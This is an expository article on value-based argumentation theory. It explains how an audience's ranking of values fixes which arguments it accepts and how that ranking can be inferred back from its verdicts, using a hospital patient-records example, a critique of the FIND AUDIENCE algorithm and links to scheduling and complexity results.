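# Inferring an audience's value ordering from the arguments it accepts

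## How a value ordering decides which arguments are accepted

Value-based argumentation is a formal theory of disputes in which people agree on the facts and on which arguments are relevant, but still disagree about what to do. Computer science researchers developed it to model legal and moral reasoning. In the theory, each argument promotes a value, such as health or privacy. The audience, meaning the person or group judging the arguments, ranks the values, and this ranking determines which arguments the audience accepts.

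Most of the theory is about deriving the arguments an audience accepts from its ranking of values. One can also start with the accepted arguments and work out which rankings would explain them. People seldom write down a ranking of their values, but many of their verdicts on arguments can be found in court decisions, committee votes and public debates. How much one can infer from these verdicts depends on exactly how a ranking determines them, which takes a few definitions to explain.

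### Arguments, attacks and defence

The starting point is Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Its frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a list of attacks, where an attack means that one argument counts against another. Which arguments are accepted depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on what the arguments are about.

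Take an invented example. A hospital must decide whether to share its patient records with medical researchers, and four arguments are on the table:

- *a*: share the records, because research on them saves lives.
- *b*: do not share them, because that would expose what patients told their doctors in confidence.
- *c*: the hospital can remove the names first, so the confidences stay safe.
- *d*: removing the names costs too much.

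Argument *d* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *a*. There are no other attacks.

In Dung's theory, a rational person accepts an argument only if she can defend it. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member, and admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Dung calls an admissible set a preferred extension if it cannot be enlarged without losing admissibility. Such a set amounts to a full position that can be defended against every attack.

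The patient-records framework has one preferred extension, {*b*, *d*}. Nothing attacks *d*, and *d* defends *b* by attacking *c*, the only attacker of *b*. Argument *a* is excluded because only *c* could defend it, and *d* rules out *c*. On Dung's account, the hospital therefore does not share its records, however much anyone values saving lives.

Other frameworks have several preferred extensions. In Dung's version of a stock example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist, since he was a Republican, and another concludes that he was, since he was a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other, so each belongs to a separate preferred extension, and there is no reason in the theory to pick one extension over the other.

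### Values and the defeat rule

For practical questions, both results look wrong. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) gives the example of two people who disagree about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote social equality, and the other wants to leave it alone to reward enterprise. Their arguments conflict, but the paper notes that neither person is likely to withdraw. The first may even agree that enterprise deserves its reward, just not at the expense of equality. The idea that an argument's acceptability depends partly on its audience goes back to the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whose influence Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace in their survey, *Value-based Argumentation*.

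Bench-Capon therefore added values and audiences to Dung's framework. A value-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and a label for the value each argument promotes. An audience is represented by its ranking of those values. In the patient-records example, *a* promotes health (H), *b* and *c* both promote privacy (P), and *d* promotes thrift (T). As *b* and *c* show, two arguments can promote the same value and still conflict.

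The ranking does its work through a single rule, which Bench-Capon stated in 2002 and kept in the fuller journal version, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003):

An argument *x* defeats an argument *y* for an audience if and only if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not rank the value of *y* above the value of *x*.

An attack exists regardless of the audience, but it is a defeat only for audiences where it succeeds. Because the condition is "does not rank above", an attack fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value strictly above the attacking argument's value. It succeeds if the attacked argument's value is ranked lower, is the same, or has not been compared with the other. So *c* defeats *b* for every audience, because both promote privacy, while *b* defeats *a* only for audiences that do not rank health above privacy.

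*From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) explicitly deletes a failed attack, whereas other formalisms reverse it. If health outranks privacy, *b* no longer attacks *a*, but *a* does not gain an attack on *b*.

An audience can therefore accept both an argument and its attacker, provided the attack fails. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, describe this attitude as "even though y, I will accept x", which is how people often talk about hard choices. For example, the hospital board can accept that sharing the records exposes confidences and still decide to share them.

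The theory assumes that each argument promotes one value, although *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the scheme to arguments that promote several. It also assumes that everyone regards every value in play as a good, and that audiences differ only over how much each one weighs. Bench-Capon further assumes that the disputants agree on which arguments to consider and on which attack which. This last assumption is convenient for predicting verdicts, but it matters much more when inferring values from verdicts, because two boards that disagree about *a* may have different attacks in mind, in which case their value rankings need not differ.

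### Why a complete ordering gives one accepted set

A value ordering here is a complete ranking of the values without ties. Deleting the attacks that fail under a given ordering leaves an ordinary Dung framework. Ordinary frameworks can have more than one preferred extension, as the Nixon case shows, but a framework produced this way has exactly one if no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments that promote the same value.

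A framework can have several preferred extensions only if its attacks form a cycle. If a cycle contains at least two values, then at some point in it an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. If every cycle contains at least two values, the surviving defeats therefore contain no cycle. Dung had already proved that a framework with no endless chain of attackers has exactly one preferred extension, and a finite framework has no such chain if it has no cycle. This single extension is called the accepted set, and it contains all the arguments that an audience with the given ordering accepts.

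Dung also defined other standards of acceptance, some more cautious than the preferred extension. He proved that they all give the same set of arguments in a framework without cycles, so interpreting an audience's verdicts there does not require knowing which standard it applies.

The proof works only if the ranking is complete. Suppose two arguments attack each other, one promoting health and the other thrift, and the audience has never compared the two values. Neither value outranks the other, so both attacks succeed and the Nixon problem recurs. As worded, Bench-Capon's 2003 theorem also covers incomplete rankings, but its proof relies on "the least preferred value in the cycle", which an incomplete ranking may not have. Bench-Capon and colleagues (2007) correct this by claiming uniqueness for complete orderings and noting that it does not hold for audiences in general. They also call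 an incomplete but consistent set of pairwise preferences an audience, though "partial ordering" is a safer name for it.

No value ordering can break a cycle of attacks among arguments that share the same value, because attacks between such arguments always succeed. Bench-Capon was uneasy about these cycles in 2002, and in his 2003 paper he took them as a sure sign of flawed reasoning. An odd cycle is a paradox in which one can consistently accept nothing, and an even cycle is a dilemma that the parties ought to resolve before they build practical arguments on it. That seems fair for values, but later in the same paper he allowed an exception for facts. To keep people from rejecting facts they dislike, he treated fact as a value that every audience ranks first. Two conflicting factual claims, such as that a pharmacy has plenty of insulin and that it does not, then attack each other at the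 same value, so each ordering has two possible accepted sets. In such disputes, what an audience accepts depends on its beliefs as well as its values.

Computing the accepted set from a value ordering, called the forward problem, is easy. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) describes a procedure that deletes the failed attacks and then labels the arguments. An argument is IN if all its remaining attackers are OUT, or if it has none, and OUT if at least one remaining attacker is IN. The labelling repeats until every argument has a label, and the IN arguments form the accepted set. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, the number of steps is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

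### The six orderings of the patient-records example

Three values have six complete orderings. One is T > P > H, which ranks thrift first and health last. Nothing attacks *d*, so it is IN. Thrift outranks privacy, so *d* defeats *c*, which is OUT. Since *c* is the only attacker of *b*, *b* is IN. Privacy outranks health, so *b* defeats *a*, which is OUT. The accepted set is therefore {*b*, *d*}. This matches the set that Dung's theory gave without any values, because no attack fails under this ordering.

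| Ordering, highest value first | *d* attacks *c* | *c* attacks *b* | *b* attacks *a* | Accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H > P > T | fails | succeeds | fails | {*a*, *c*, *d*} |
| P > H > T | fails | succeeds | succeeds | {*a*, *c*, *d*} |
| P > T > H | fails | succeeds | succeeds | {*a*, *c*, *d*} |
| H > T > P | succeeds | succeeds | fails | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
| T > H > P | succeeds | succeeds | fails | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
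| T > P > H | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | {*b*, *d*} |

In the rows for P > H > T and P > T > H, the audience accepts *a* even though *b* defeats it. A defeat counts only if the audience accepts the defeating argument, and here the audience rejects *b* because it accepts *c*, which defeats *b*.

Each accepted set corresponds to a different policy. An audience can accept arguments that favour conflicting actions, so Bench-Capon and colleagues say that it should act on the accepted arguments that have no failed attacks. With {*a*, *c*, *d*}, *d*'s attack on *c* fails, so the board admits that removing names is expensive but pays for it and shares the anonymised records. With {*a*, *b*, *d*}, *b*'s attack on *a* fails, so the board shares the records with names included. With {*b*, *d*}, it shares nothing.

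Some verdicts do not depend on the ordering. An argument is objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ordering, subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under some but not all, and indefensible if it is accepted under none. (Kim and colleagues also count an argument accepted under every ordering as subjectively accepted.) Here *d* is objectively acceptable, and *a*, *b* and *c* are subjectively acceptable. No argument is indefensible, but *b* would be if *d* were removed, because *c* would then have no attackers and it promotes the same value as *b*. The accepted set would then be {*a*, *c*} under all six orderings.

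The values assigned to the arguments can matter as much as which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon's main example in 2003 has the same chain of four arguments. In it, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and takes some of hers.

Suppose Hal takes Carla's insulin to save his life. Argument A is that a person may use another's property to save his life. B is that Hal infringed Carla's property rights, and C is that he did not if he compensates her. D is that he may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty. B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A and D promote life, while B and C promote property. An audience that ranks life above property ignores B's attack on A, so it accepts A. An audience that ranks property above life ignores D's attack on C, so C defeats B and this audience also accepts A.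 Because A is accepted whichever value ranks higher, it is called objectively acceptable.

The hospital's argument *a* lacks this protection only because *d* promotes a third value. An audience can therefore rank thrift above privacy and privacy above health, and *a* is rejected under that ordering alone.

An argument that has an attacker can be objectively acceptable only if some arguments share a value. If every argument has a different value, some ordering ranks the attacker's value first, and an audience with that ordering accepts the attacker and rejects the argument it attacks.

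### The inverse problem

The inverse problem is to take a value-based argumentation framework and some verdicts on its arguments, and find the value orderings that would produce those verdicts. A fitting ordering is one that reproduces every observed verdict. A forced preference is a preference between two values that holds in every fitting ordering. The ordering is underdetermined when more than one fits the verdicts.

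The inverse problem is well defined whether or not the audience had an ordering in mind before it reached its verdicts. It may not have had one. The philosopher John Searle, whom Bench-Capon and colleagues quote, thought that preferences are typically products of practical reasoning, not inputs to it.

The best evidence is the whole accepted set, where the observer knows the audience's verdict on every argument. If the hospital board accepts exactly *b* and *d*, only the ordering T > P > H fits the table. If it accepts exactly *a*, *b* and *d*, two orderings fit. Both rank thrift and health above privacy, but they differ on whether thrift ranks above health, so the observer can't tell which of those two the board prefers. If it accepts exactly *a*, *c* and *d*, the board must rank privacy above thrift, but health could be anywhere in the ordering. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast algorithm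 for evidence of this kind.

An observer often has only some of the verdicts. A board's minutes might record only that it accepted *a* and rejected *c*. In a framework this small, those two verdicts are enough to identify the whole set, since only {*a*, *b*, *d*} matches them. Missing verdicts are harder to infer when there are more arguments and values.

How much a single verdict reveals about the board's value ordering depends on the argument and the verdict. Every ordering accepts *d*, so learning that the board accepts it reveals nothing. Learning that the board accepts *a* rules out one of the six orderings, but the other five don't all agree on the preference between any two values. If the board rejects *a*, its ordering must be the one that acceptance would have ruled out. In this example, one can read these answers off the table, but Kim and colleagues point out that *k* values have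 *k*! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten values.

Verdicts on arguments also carry less information than a record of which attacks succeeded, which Sadowski and Chudziak take as their starting point in a related inverse problem. The orderings H > P > T and P > H > T differ over whether *b* defeats *a*, but both give the accepted set {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Someone who sees only that set therefore cannot tell the orderings apart, though observing whether the attack succeeded would distinguish them.

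Some sets of accepted arguments fit no value ordering. The four arguments in the hospital's dispute have sixteen subsets, but only three can be the accepted set under some ordering. No ordering explains a board that accepts both *b* and *c*, for instance. Giving *b* and *c* different values would allow both, but relabelling does not always help. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) contains a framework in which two rival arguments attack each other and both attack a third, while a fourth, which nothing attacks, attacks one of the rivals. An audience can always accept at least one of the rivals, whatever values the arguments are assigned and however the audience ranks them. An audience that rejects both rivals and accepts the other two arguments is either judging by something other than a ranking of values or working from a different set of attacks than the one the observer wrote down.

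## Finding an ordering when the whole accepted set is known

If the hospital board publishes its verdict on every argument, a fitting ordering can be found by computing the accepted set for each possible ordering until one matches the verdicts. With ten values, that could take millions of runs. Working backwards from the verdicts is much faster, because each one limits where certain values can rank.

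Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains* (2004), published FIND AUDIENCE, an algorithm for finding a value ordering when the whole accepted set is known. Bench-Capon and colleagues republished it with small changes in 2007. Both versions contain a mistake and can return a wrong answer. The problem is still as easy as the two papers claim, and a different algorithm solves it.

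### What each verdict requires

Let *S* be the set of arguments that the audience accepted, and assume as before that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. For a given ordering, *S* is a stable extension if no member defeats another and every argument outside *S* is defeated by some member. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that the accepted set is always stable.

The converse also holds, because every stable set is a preferred extension and a complete ordering has only one preferred extension. Any argument that defeats a member of a stable set lies outside the set, so some member defeats it in turn, and the set defends itself. No other argument can be added without conflict, because a member already defeats every argument outside the set. So an ordering fits the verdicts exactly when it makes *S* stable, which can be checked one argument at a time.

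When one accepted argument attacks another, the attack must fail, so the audience must rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. This is a forced preference. If the two arguments promote the same value, the attack cannot fail, so no ordering fits the accepted set.

A rejected argument needs an accepted argument that defeats it. There are four possibilities:

- No accepted argument attacks it. Then no ordering fits.
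- An accepted argument with the same value attacks it. That attack always succeeds, so the rejection reveals nothing about the ordering.
- All its accepted attackers promote one other value. The audience must rank that value above the rejected argument's value, which is another forced preference.
- Its accepted attackers promote several other values. At least one of these must rank above the rejected argument's value, but the verdict does not settle which one.

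The last case is an either-or condition. If the board rejects an argument that promotes health, and the accepted arguments attacking it promote privacy and thrift, then the board ranks at least one of privacy and thrift above health.

Attacks by rejected arguments impose no conditions on the value ordering. When a rejected argument attacks an accepted one, it doesn't matter whether the attack succeeds, because some accepted argument defeats the attacker.

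In the patient-records example, *d* (thrift) attacks *c* (privacy), *c* attacks *b* (privacy), and *b* attacks *a* (health). The conditions give the following results for five possible sets of verdicts.

| Accepted set | Attacks between accepted arguments | Rejected arguments | Fitting orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*b*, *d*} | none | *b* must defeat *a*, so P > H; *d* must defeat *c*, so T > P | T > P > H |
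| {*a*, *b*, *d*} | *b*'s attack on *a* must fail, so H > P | *d* must defeat *c*, so T > P | P last, H and T in either order |
| {*a*, *c*, *d*} | *d*'s attack on *c* must fail, so P > T | *c* defeats *b* under every ordering | P above T, H anywhere |
| {*a*, *d*} | none | no accepted argument attacks *b* | none |
| {*b*, *c*, *d*} | *c*'s attack on *b* cannot fail | irrelevant | none |

A result of "none" means that no ordering fits the whole set, but an ordering may still accept individual members. For example, no ordering fits {*d*}, because *d* doesn't attack *b*, yet every ordering accepts *d*. Bench-Capon and colleagues use this point to explain how their algorithm can be fast even though they prove that it is hard to decide whether any ordering accepts a single given argument.

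When no ordering fits, the observer may also have written down the wrong attacks. An example in Dunne and Bench-Capon appears to contain such a slip. They retell the story of Hal, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin, with these four arguments:

- Danger: Hal should leave the insulin, because taking it may endanger Carla's life.
- Need: he may take it, because otherwise he will die and the threat to Carla is only potential.
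- Property: he may not take it, because it is hers.
- Replacement: he can replace it once the emergency is over.

The arguments danger and need promote the value life, and the arguments property and replacement promote the value property. According to the paper's text, need attacks danger, property attacks need, replacement attacks property, and danger attacks replacement. The paper gives {need, property} as the accepted set for an audience that ranks life above property.

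With those attacks, no ordering produces that set, because it leaves out both replacement and replacement's only attacker, danger. The paper's reason for the last attack is that Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin. That is the reasoning of the need argument, and the published set fits if need attacks replacement instead, so the text probably names the wrong attacker.

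### The FIND AUDIENCE algorithm

Dunne and Bench-Capon designed the algorithm for people taking part in a dispute. They thought a participant often knows which arguments he wants accepted before he knows how he ranks the values. Before speaking, he should check whether his favoured arguments are the accepted set for some audience, and whether he is willing to adopt the ordering this requires. If both hold, he should stay silent. If not, he should look for a new argument that would make both hold. He has to repeat the check as the dispute grows, so it needs to be fast.

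FIND AUDIENCE takes a framework and a target set *S*, and builds up a list of preferences:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For each attack between two members of *S*, report failure if both promote the same value. Otherwise, list a preference for the attacked argument's value over the attacker's.
3. Add all preferences that follow by transitivity. If the list has H > P and P > T, for instance, add H > T.
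4. Report failure if the list ranks any two values both ways.
5. Go through the arguments outside *S*. For each such argument *z*:
   - (a) If some member of *S* promotes the same value as *z*, look for a member of *S* that attacks *z* and whose value the list does not rank below *z*'s. Report failure if there is none.
   - (b) If no member of *S* promotes the value of *z*, pick any member of *S* that attacks *z*, and list a preference for its value over *z*'s. Report failure if no member of *S* attacks *z*.
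6. Return the result.

The 2004 version returns any one complete ordering that agrees with the list, while the 2007 version returns a partial ordering made up of the list and everything that follows from it by transitivity. The 2007 version has the stronger guarantee that every complete ordering that agrees with the list has *S* as its accepted set.

Both papers give the running time as O(*n*²) for *n* arguments, meaning that it grows no faster than the square of *n*. The 2007 proof contains no justification for this bound. The bound is plausible for steps 2 and 5, which go through pairs of arguments. It is more doubtful for step 3, because the textbook method for adding all implied preferences among *k* values takes about *k*³ operations, and *k* can be as large as *n*.

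### What step 5a leaves out

Suppose the target is {*a*, *b*, *d*}. In step 2, the algorithm finds that *b* attacks *a* and lists H > P. Steps 3 and 4 change nothing. The only argument outside the set is *c*. It promotes privacy, as does the accepted argument *b*, so step 5a applies. The algorithm looks for an accepted attacker of *c* whose value is not ranked below privacy on the list. It finds *d*, whose value, thrift, is not on the list, so it records nothing. The result is only H > P.

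Three complete orderings agree with H > P. Two of them, H > T > P and T > H > P, give {*a*, *b*, *d*}, but the third, H > P > T, gives {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The 2004 version can return the third ordering, and the 2007 version wrongly states that all three give {*a*, *b*, *d*}.

This matters for the use Dunne and Bench-Capon had in mind. A board member who wants the records shared with names included would learn that she only has to rank health above privacy, and would stop arguing. A colleague who also ranks health above privacy, but ranks privacy above thrift, would then accept *c* and have the names removed.

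The mistake comes from how the defeat rule treats values that the audience has not compared. Under that rule, *d* defeats *c* unless the audience ranks privacy above thrift, and an audience whose only preference is H > P has not ranked the two. Applying the rule directly to this partial ordering does give the accepted set {*a*, *b*, *d*}. But a complete ordering has to rank privacy and thrift, and if it ranks privacy higher, *d*'s attack fails.

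Bench-Capon and colleagues draw the necessary distinction later in the same paper. They say that *x* "definitely attacks" *y* if *x* attacks *y* and either the two arguments promote the same value or the audience ranks *x*'s value above *y*'s. A definite attack succeeds however one completes the ordering. In their dialogue procedure, a proponent defends a set of arguments against an opponent. When the proponent brings in an argument whose attack succeeds without being definite, the proponent must also commit to the preference that makes it definite, and step 5a requires the same commitment.

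FIND AUDIENCE can also approve a set that no ordering produces. In one example, the accepted arguments are *u*, which promotes value A, and *v*, which promotes value B, and nothing attacks either. There are also two rejected arguments. One promotes B and is attacked only by *u*, and the other promotes A and is attacked only by *v*. Rejecting the first requires A > B and rejecting the second requires B > A. No ordering satisfies both, so {*u*, *v*} cannot be the accepted set. But the algorithm checks each rejected argument against an empty list, finds no problem, and returns the empty list, which on the 2007 reading means that every ordering works.

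Its reports of failure are correct, however. Step 5a fails only when the forced preferences already rank the rejected argument's value above those of all its accepted attackers, and then no ordering fits. Step 5b may record preferences that are not forced, because it picks an attacker arbitrarily, but this does no harm. It deals with values that no accepted argument promotes, and these can always go at the bottom of the ordering, below the values of all accepted attackers. The problem arises only with rejected arguments that share a value with an accepted one, as *c* does with *b*.

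There seems to be no published correction. The counterexamples here are not from the literature, but they are small enough to check by hand.

### Why recording a preference is not enough

One repair is to make step 5a record a preference, as step 5b does. For {*a*, *b*, *d*}, the algorithm would then add T > P when it chooses *d* as the attacker of *c*. The list would become H > P and T > P, and the two complete orderings that agree with it are the two that fit the set. The repaired algorithm also detects that {*u*, *v*} is impossible, because after recording a preference for one rejected argument, it finds no suitable attacker for the other.

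It can still go wrong when a rejected argument has several accepted attackers. Consider a framework with five arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attackers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y1* | B | none | accepted |
| *y2* | C | none | accepted |
| *y3* | A | none | accepted |
| *z* | A | *y1*, *y2* | rejected |
| *w* | B | *y3* | rejected |

Only *y3* can defeat *w*, so A must rank above B. That means *y1* cannot defeat *z*, so *y2* must defeat it, which requires C to rank above A. The only ordering that fits is C > A > B.

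If the repaired algorithm processes *z* first and picks *y1*, it records B > A. The only accepted attacker of *w* promotes A, which the list now ranks below B, so the algorithm reports failure when it reaches *w* even though an ordering fits, an error the original algorithm never makes.

Considering *w* first would have avoided the problem here, which suggests dealing first with rejected arguments that have a single accepted attacker. That doesn't work in general. Take four values, A, B, C and D, and give each one accepted argument that nothing attacks. Add three rejected arguments:

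- one with value A, which the B and C arguments attack
- one with value B, which the A and D arguments attack
- one with value D, which the A and B arguments attack

All three arguments have two attackers, so none has priority. If the algorithm picks B > A for the first, it must pick D > B for the second, and then D outranks both attackers of the third. Yet the ordering C > A > B > D fits the accepted set.

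The algorithm could go back and try other choices, but twenty rejected arguments with two possible attackers each already allow more than a million combinations.

### Ranking the values from the top

One can avoid choosing an attacker by filling the ranking from the top. Each condition only requires a value to rank below certain others, so a value can be placed once the ranking contains all the values that forced preferences put above it and at least one value from each either-or condition on it.

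1. For each attack between accepted arguments, report that no ordering fits if both promote the same value. Otherwise, the attacker's value must wait for the attacked argument's value.
2. For each rejected argument, list the values of its accepted attackers. If the list is empty, report that no ordering fits. If the list includes the rejected argument's own value, ignore the argument. Otherwise, its value must wait for at least one value on the list.
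3. Give the next place in the ranking to any value that has nothing left to wait for. Repeat until every value has a place, or until none of the remaining values qualifies. In the latter case, report that no ordering fits.

For {*a*, *b*, *d*}, privacy can be placed only after both health and thrift, which can be placed at any point. The method places those two in either order and then privacy, so it can produce both fitting orderings and no others. In the five-argument example, A can be placed only after B or C, B only after A, and C at any point. The method therefore places C, then A, then B. In the impossible example, A and B can each be placed only after the other, so the method stops at once and correctly reports that no ordering fits.

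If the method places every value, the resulting ordering makes *S* stable and therefore fits. Each attack between accepted arguments fails because the method placed the attacked argument's value earlier, and so ranked it higher. Each rejected argument has an accepted attacker whose value is the same as its own or was placed earlier, so that attacker defeats it.

The method never gets stuck when a fitting ordering exists. Suppose it has placed some of the values but not all, and let *v* be the highest value in the fitting ordering that it has not yet placed. The method has already placed every value above *v* in that ordering. The conditions on *v* only require certain values to be above it, and the fitting ordering satisfies them all. So the method has already placed all the values that must be above *v*, and it can place *v* next.

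A condition depends only on which values already have a place, so it does not matter if the method placed the earlier values in a different sequence from the fitting ordering. No choice in step 3 can be a bad one either, because placing a value never stops another from qualifying. The method can also produce any fitting ordering by placing the values in that ordering's sequence.

The method is also fast. A program keeps a count of each value's unmet conditions and lowers the count whenever it places a value that satisfies one of them. It needs to look at each attack only a fixed number of times, so if every value belongs to at least one argument, the running time is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. Finding an ordering therefore takes about as long as computing the accepted set from a known ordering. A framework of *n* arguments has at most *n*² attacks,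 so the O(*n*²) bound that Dunne and Bench-Capon claimed does hold.

One can also recover the partial ordering that the 2007 version was meant to return. To do this, one keeps the preferences from the attacks between accepted arguments. Then, for each rejected argument that step 2 did not ignore, one finds the value that ranks highest in the finished ordering among those of its accepted attackers, and records a preference for that value over the rejected argument's. These preferences cannot conflict, because they all agree with the finished ordering. They also make the attacks definite, so every completion of the partial ordering gives *S*. For {*a*, *b*, *d*} the result is H > P and T > P. Step 5a should have recorded this, but one can't know which attacker to pick until the ranking is complete.

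If the framework contains a cycle of attacks among arguments that share a value, the method still finds an ordering under which *S* is a stable extension, though *S* may not be the only stable extension under that ordering, as in the dispute over the pharmacy's insulin.

### When the set is only a defensible position

Bench-Capon and colleagues also suggest a variant of FIND AUDIENCE for finding an ordering under which *S* is admissible but may be only part of what the audience accepts. In the variant, the loop in step 5 covers only outside arguments that attack a member of *S*, and each of these must itself be attacked by some member of *S*.

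The variant as printed is too strict. The set {*a*} is admissible for every audience that ranks health above privacy, since *b*'s attack then fails. But the variant looks for a member of {*a*} that attacks *b*, finds none, and reports failure.

Ranking from the top handles this case with a small change. Suppose an outside argument *z* attacks a member *s*. If some member of *S* attacks *z* and promotes the same value as *z*, the attack on *s* needs no check. Otherwise, *z*'s value can be ranked only after the value of *s* or the value of a member of *S* that attacks *z*. For {*a*}, this means ranking privacy after health. The earlier proof still applies because these conditions again only require certain values to be above another.

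The observer still has to know the whole defensible set. An observer who knows only that the board accepts *a* would have to work out which other arguments the board uses to defend it, and there may be very many combinations.

### The same problem in scheduling

Scheduling researchers had already solved the core of this problem, with jobs in place of values and the order of doing the jobs in place of the ranking. In *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*, Möhring, Skutella and Stork (1999) distinguish AND constraints, under which a job must wait for all its predecessors, from OR constraints, under which it must wait for at least one of them. Forced preferences work like AND constraints, and either-or conditions work like OR constraints.

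Taking a machine apart involves both kinds of constraint. Some parts have to come out before others, but if a part can be reached from several directions, only one of them needs to be cleared. Büsing, Draeger and Mathwieser give this as a motivating example in *Parameterized complexity of scheduling unit-time jobs with generalized precedence constraints* (2025), and credit it to earlier work on disassembly.

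Möhring and colleagues give a linear-time algorithm that deduces further AND/OR constraints from the given ones, and they show that it can also check whether any schedule satisfies them all. *Scheduling with AND/OR precedence constraints* (2004) is their fuller treatment. Once the verdicts have been translated into conditions on values, there is therefore a known fast way to find an ordering that fits them. The translation depends on the theory of argumentation, in particular the fact that a complete ordering has exactly one accepted set, which is stable.

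The harder questions in scheduling are about finding a good schedule, not just one that meets the constraints, so finding the best value ordering by some measure may also be harder than finding one that fits. Büsing and colleagues study jobs that all take the same time. With two machines, the problem can be solved quickly if the constraints are all AND constraints or all OR constraints. They prove that it becomes NP-hard when the two kinds occur together, which means that no fast general algorithm is known and most researchers expect that none exists. A value ordering is more like a schedule for a single machine, so this result does not show that the inverse problem is hard.

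### Changing an existing ordering as little as possible

An observer often starts with some idea of how the audience ranks the values. If the verdicts contradict it, she may want to revise as few preferences as possible, but finding the smallest revision is much harder than finding an ordering from scratch.

Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, in *Robustness in Single-Audience Value-based Abstract Argumentation* (2025), study how many changes to an audience's preferences it takes to overturn a verdict. They describe the audience by a list of preferences, which may leave some values unranked, and count each added or deleted preference as one change. In one example, an analyst models a dispute over whether to give money to a poor family. Under the preferences she assumes, the audience accepts two of the arguments against giving. Overturning the first of these verdicts would take at least 23 changes,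 but overturning the second would take only two. The analyst can therefore rely on the first verdict even if she is wrong about several of the audience's preferences.

They also consider sets that are not extensions under the assumed preferences, and ask whether such a set would still not be an extension after any consistent revision of those preferences with at most a given number of changes. For stable extensions, they prove this question is coNP-complete. The opposite question, whether some such revision makes the set a stable extension, is therefore NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

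Part of the proof uses arguments that attack themselves, which value-based frameworks normally exclude because they are cycles within one value. But the difficulty remains without such arguments. Suppose the audience accepts an argument for liberty and many arguments that attack it, each promoting a different value. All those attacks must fail, so liberty must rank above each of these values. Suppose also that the observer's list already includes other values, each ranked above several of the attackers' values. If she adds a preference for liberty over one of these other values, then by transitivity liberty also outranks everything below that value, and several attacks fail at once.

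To make as few changes as possible, she has to pick the fewest further values that together cover all the attackers. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and Fazzinga and colleagues use it in their proof for revisions that only add preferences. If she doesn't need to minimize changes, finding an ordering is trivial here because she can put liberty first.

The difficulty also depends on the number of values. Fazzinga and colleagues show that if this number is fixed, trying every possible revision takes polynomial time for stable extensions. With three values, as in the hospital's dispute, there are few enough possible preferences that an observer could find the smallest revision by hand.

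## Finding an ordering when only some verdicts are known

Ranking the values from the top works only if the observer knows the audience's verdict on every argument. Suppose the hospital's minutes record only that the board accepted *a*, the argument for sharing the records. Only *b*, the argument about confidences, attacks *a*. The board may have accepted *b* too, in which case it ranks health above privacy and the attack fails. Or it may have rejected *b*, in which case it accepted *c* and ranks privacy above thrift. The observer has to guess the verdict on *b* before she can say anything about the values.

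In a larger framework, a guess about one argument usually requires further guesses about its attackers.

### How one verdict can hide a logic puzzle

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether any value ordering accepts a single given argument is NP-complete. A proposed ordering is easy to check by computing the set of arguments it accepts. They show that finding one is hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about arguments.

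A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Each clause names three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The translation has three parts:

- Each variable gets four arguments, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, that attack one another in a ring: *p* attacks *q*, *q* attacks *r*, *r* attacks *s*, and *s* attacks *p*. Arguments *p* and *r* promote a value that can be called Yes, and *q* and *s* promote a value No. Every variable has its own Yes and No.
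- Each clause gets one argument. If the clause contains a variable, that variable's *p* attacks the clause argument. If it contains the negation, the variable's *q* attacks it.
- Every clause argument attacks one final argument, *f*. The clause arguments and *f* all promote one further value.

If the audience ranks Yes above No, it accepts *p* and *r* and rejects *q* and *s*. The opposite ranking reverses all four verdicts. Each ring therefore sets its variable to true or false, depending on the ranking.

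The clause arguments share a value with *f*, so their attacks on it always succeed, and an audience accepts *f* only if it rejects every clause argument. To reject a clause argument, the audience must accept at least one of its three attackers, which means that at least one part of the clause is true. The audience can rank the shared value last so that the attacks on the clause arguments also succeed. An audience can therefore accept *f* under some ordering exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

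The paper illustrates this with three variables and the clauses "*x* or *y* or *z*", "not *x* or *y* or not *z*" and "*x* or not *y* or *z*". The framework has 16 arguments and 7 values, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Making *x* and *y* true satisfies all three clauses, so an audience accepts *f* if it ranks Yes above No for those two variables and puts the shared value last.

An observer who knew whether the audience accepts *p* or *q* in each ring could work out all the other verdicts, then find an ordering by ranking the values from the top. From the verdict on *f*, she can infer only that the audience rejected every clause argument, not which attacker defeated each one. She also can't guess each attacker independently, because no audience accepts both *p* and *q* of the same variable. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose between *p* and *q* across the rings.

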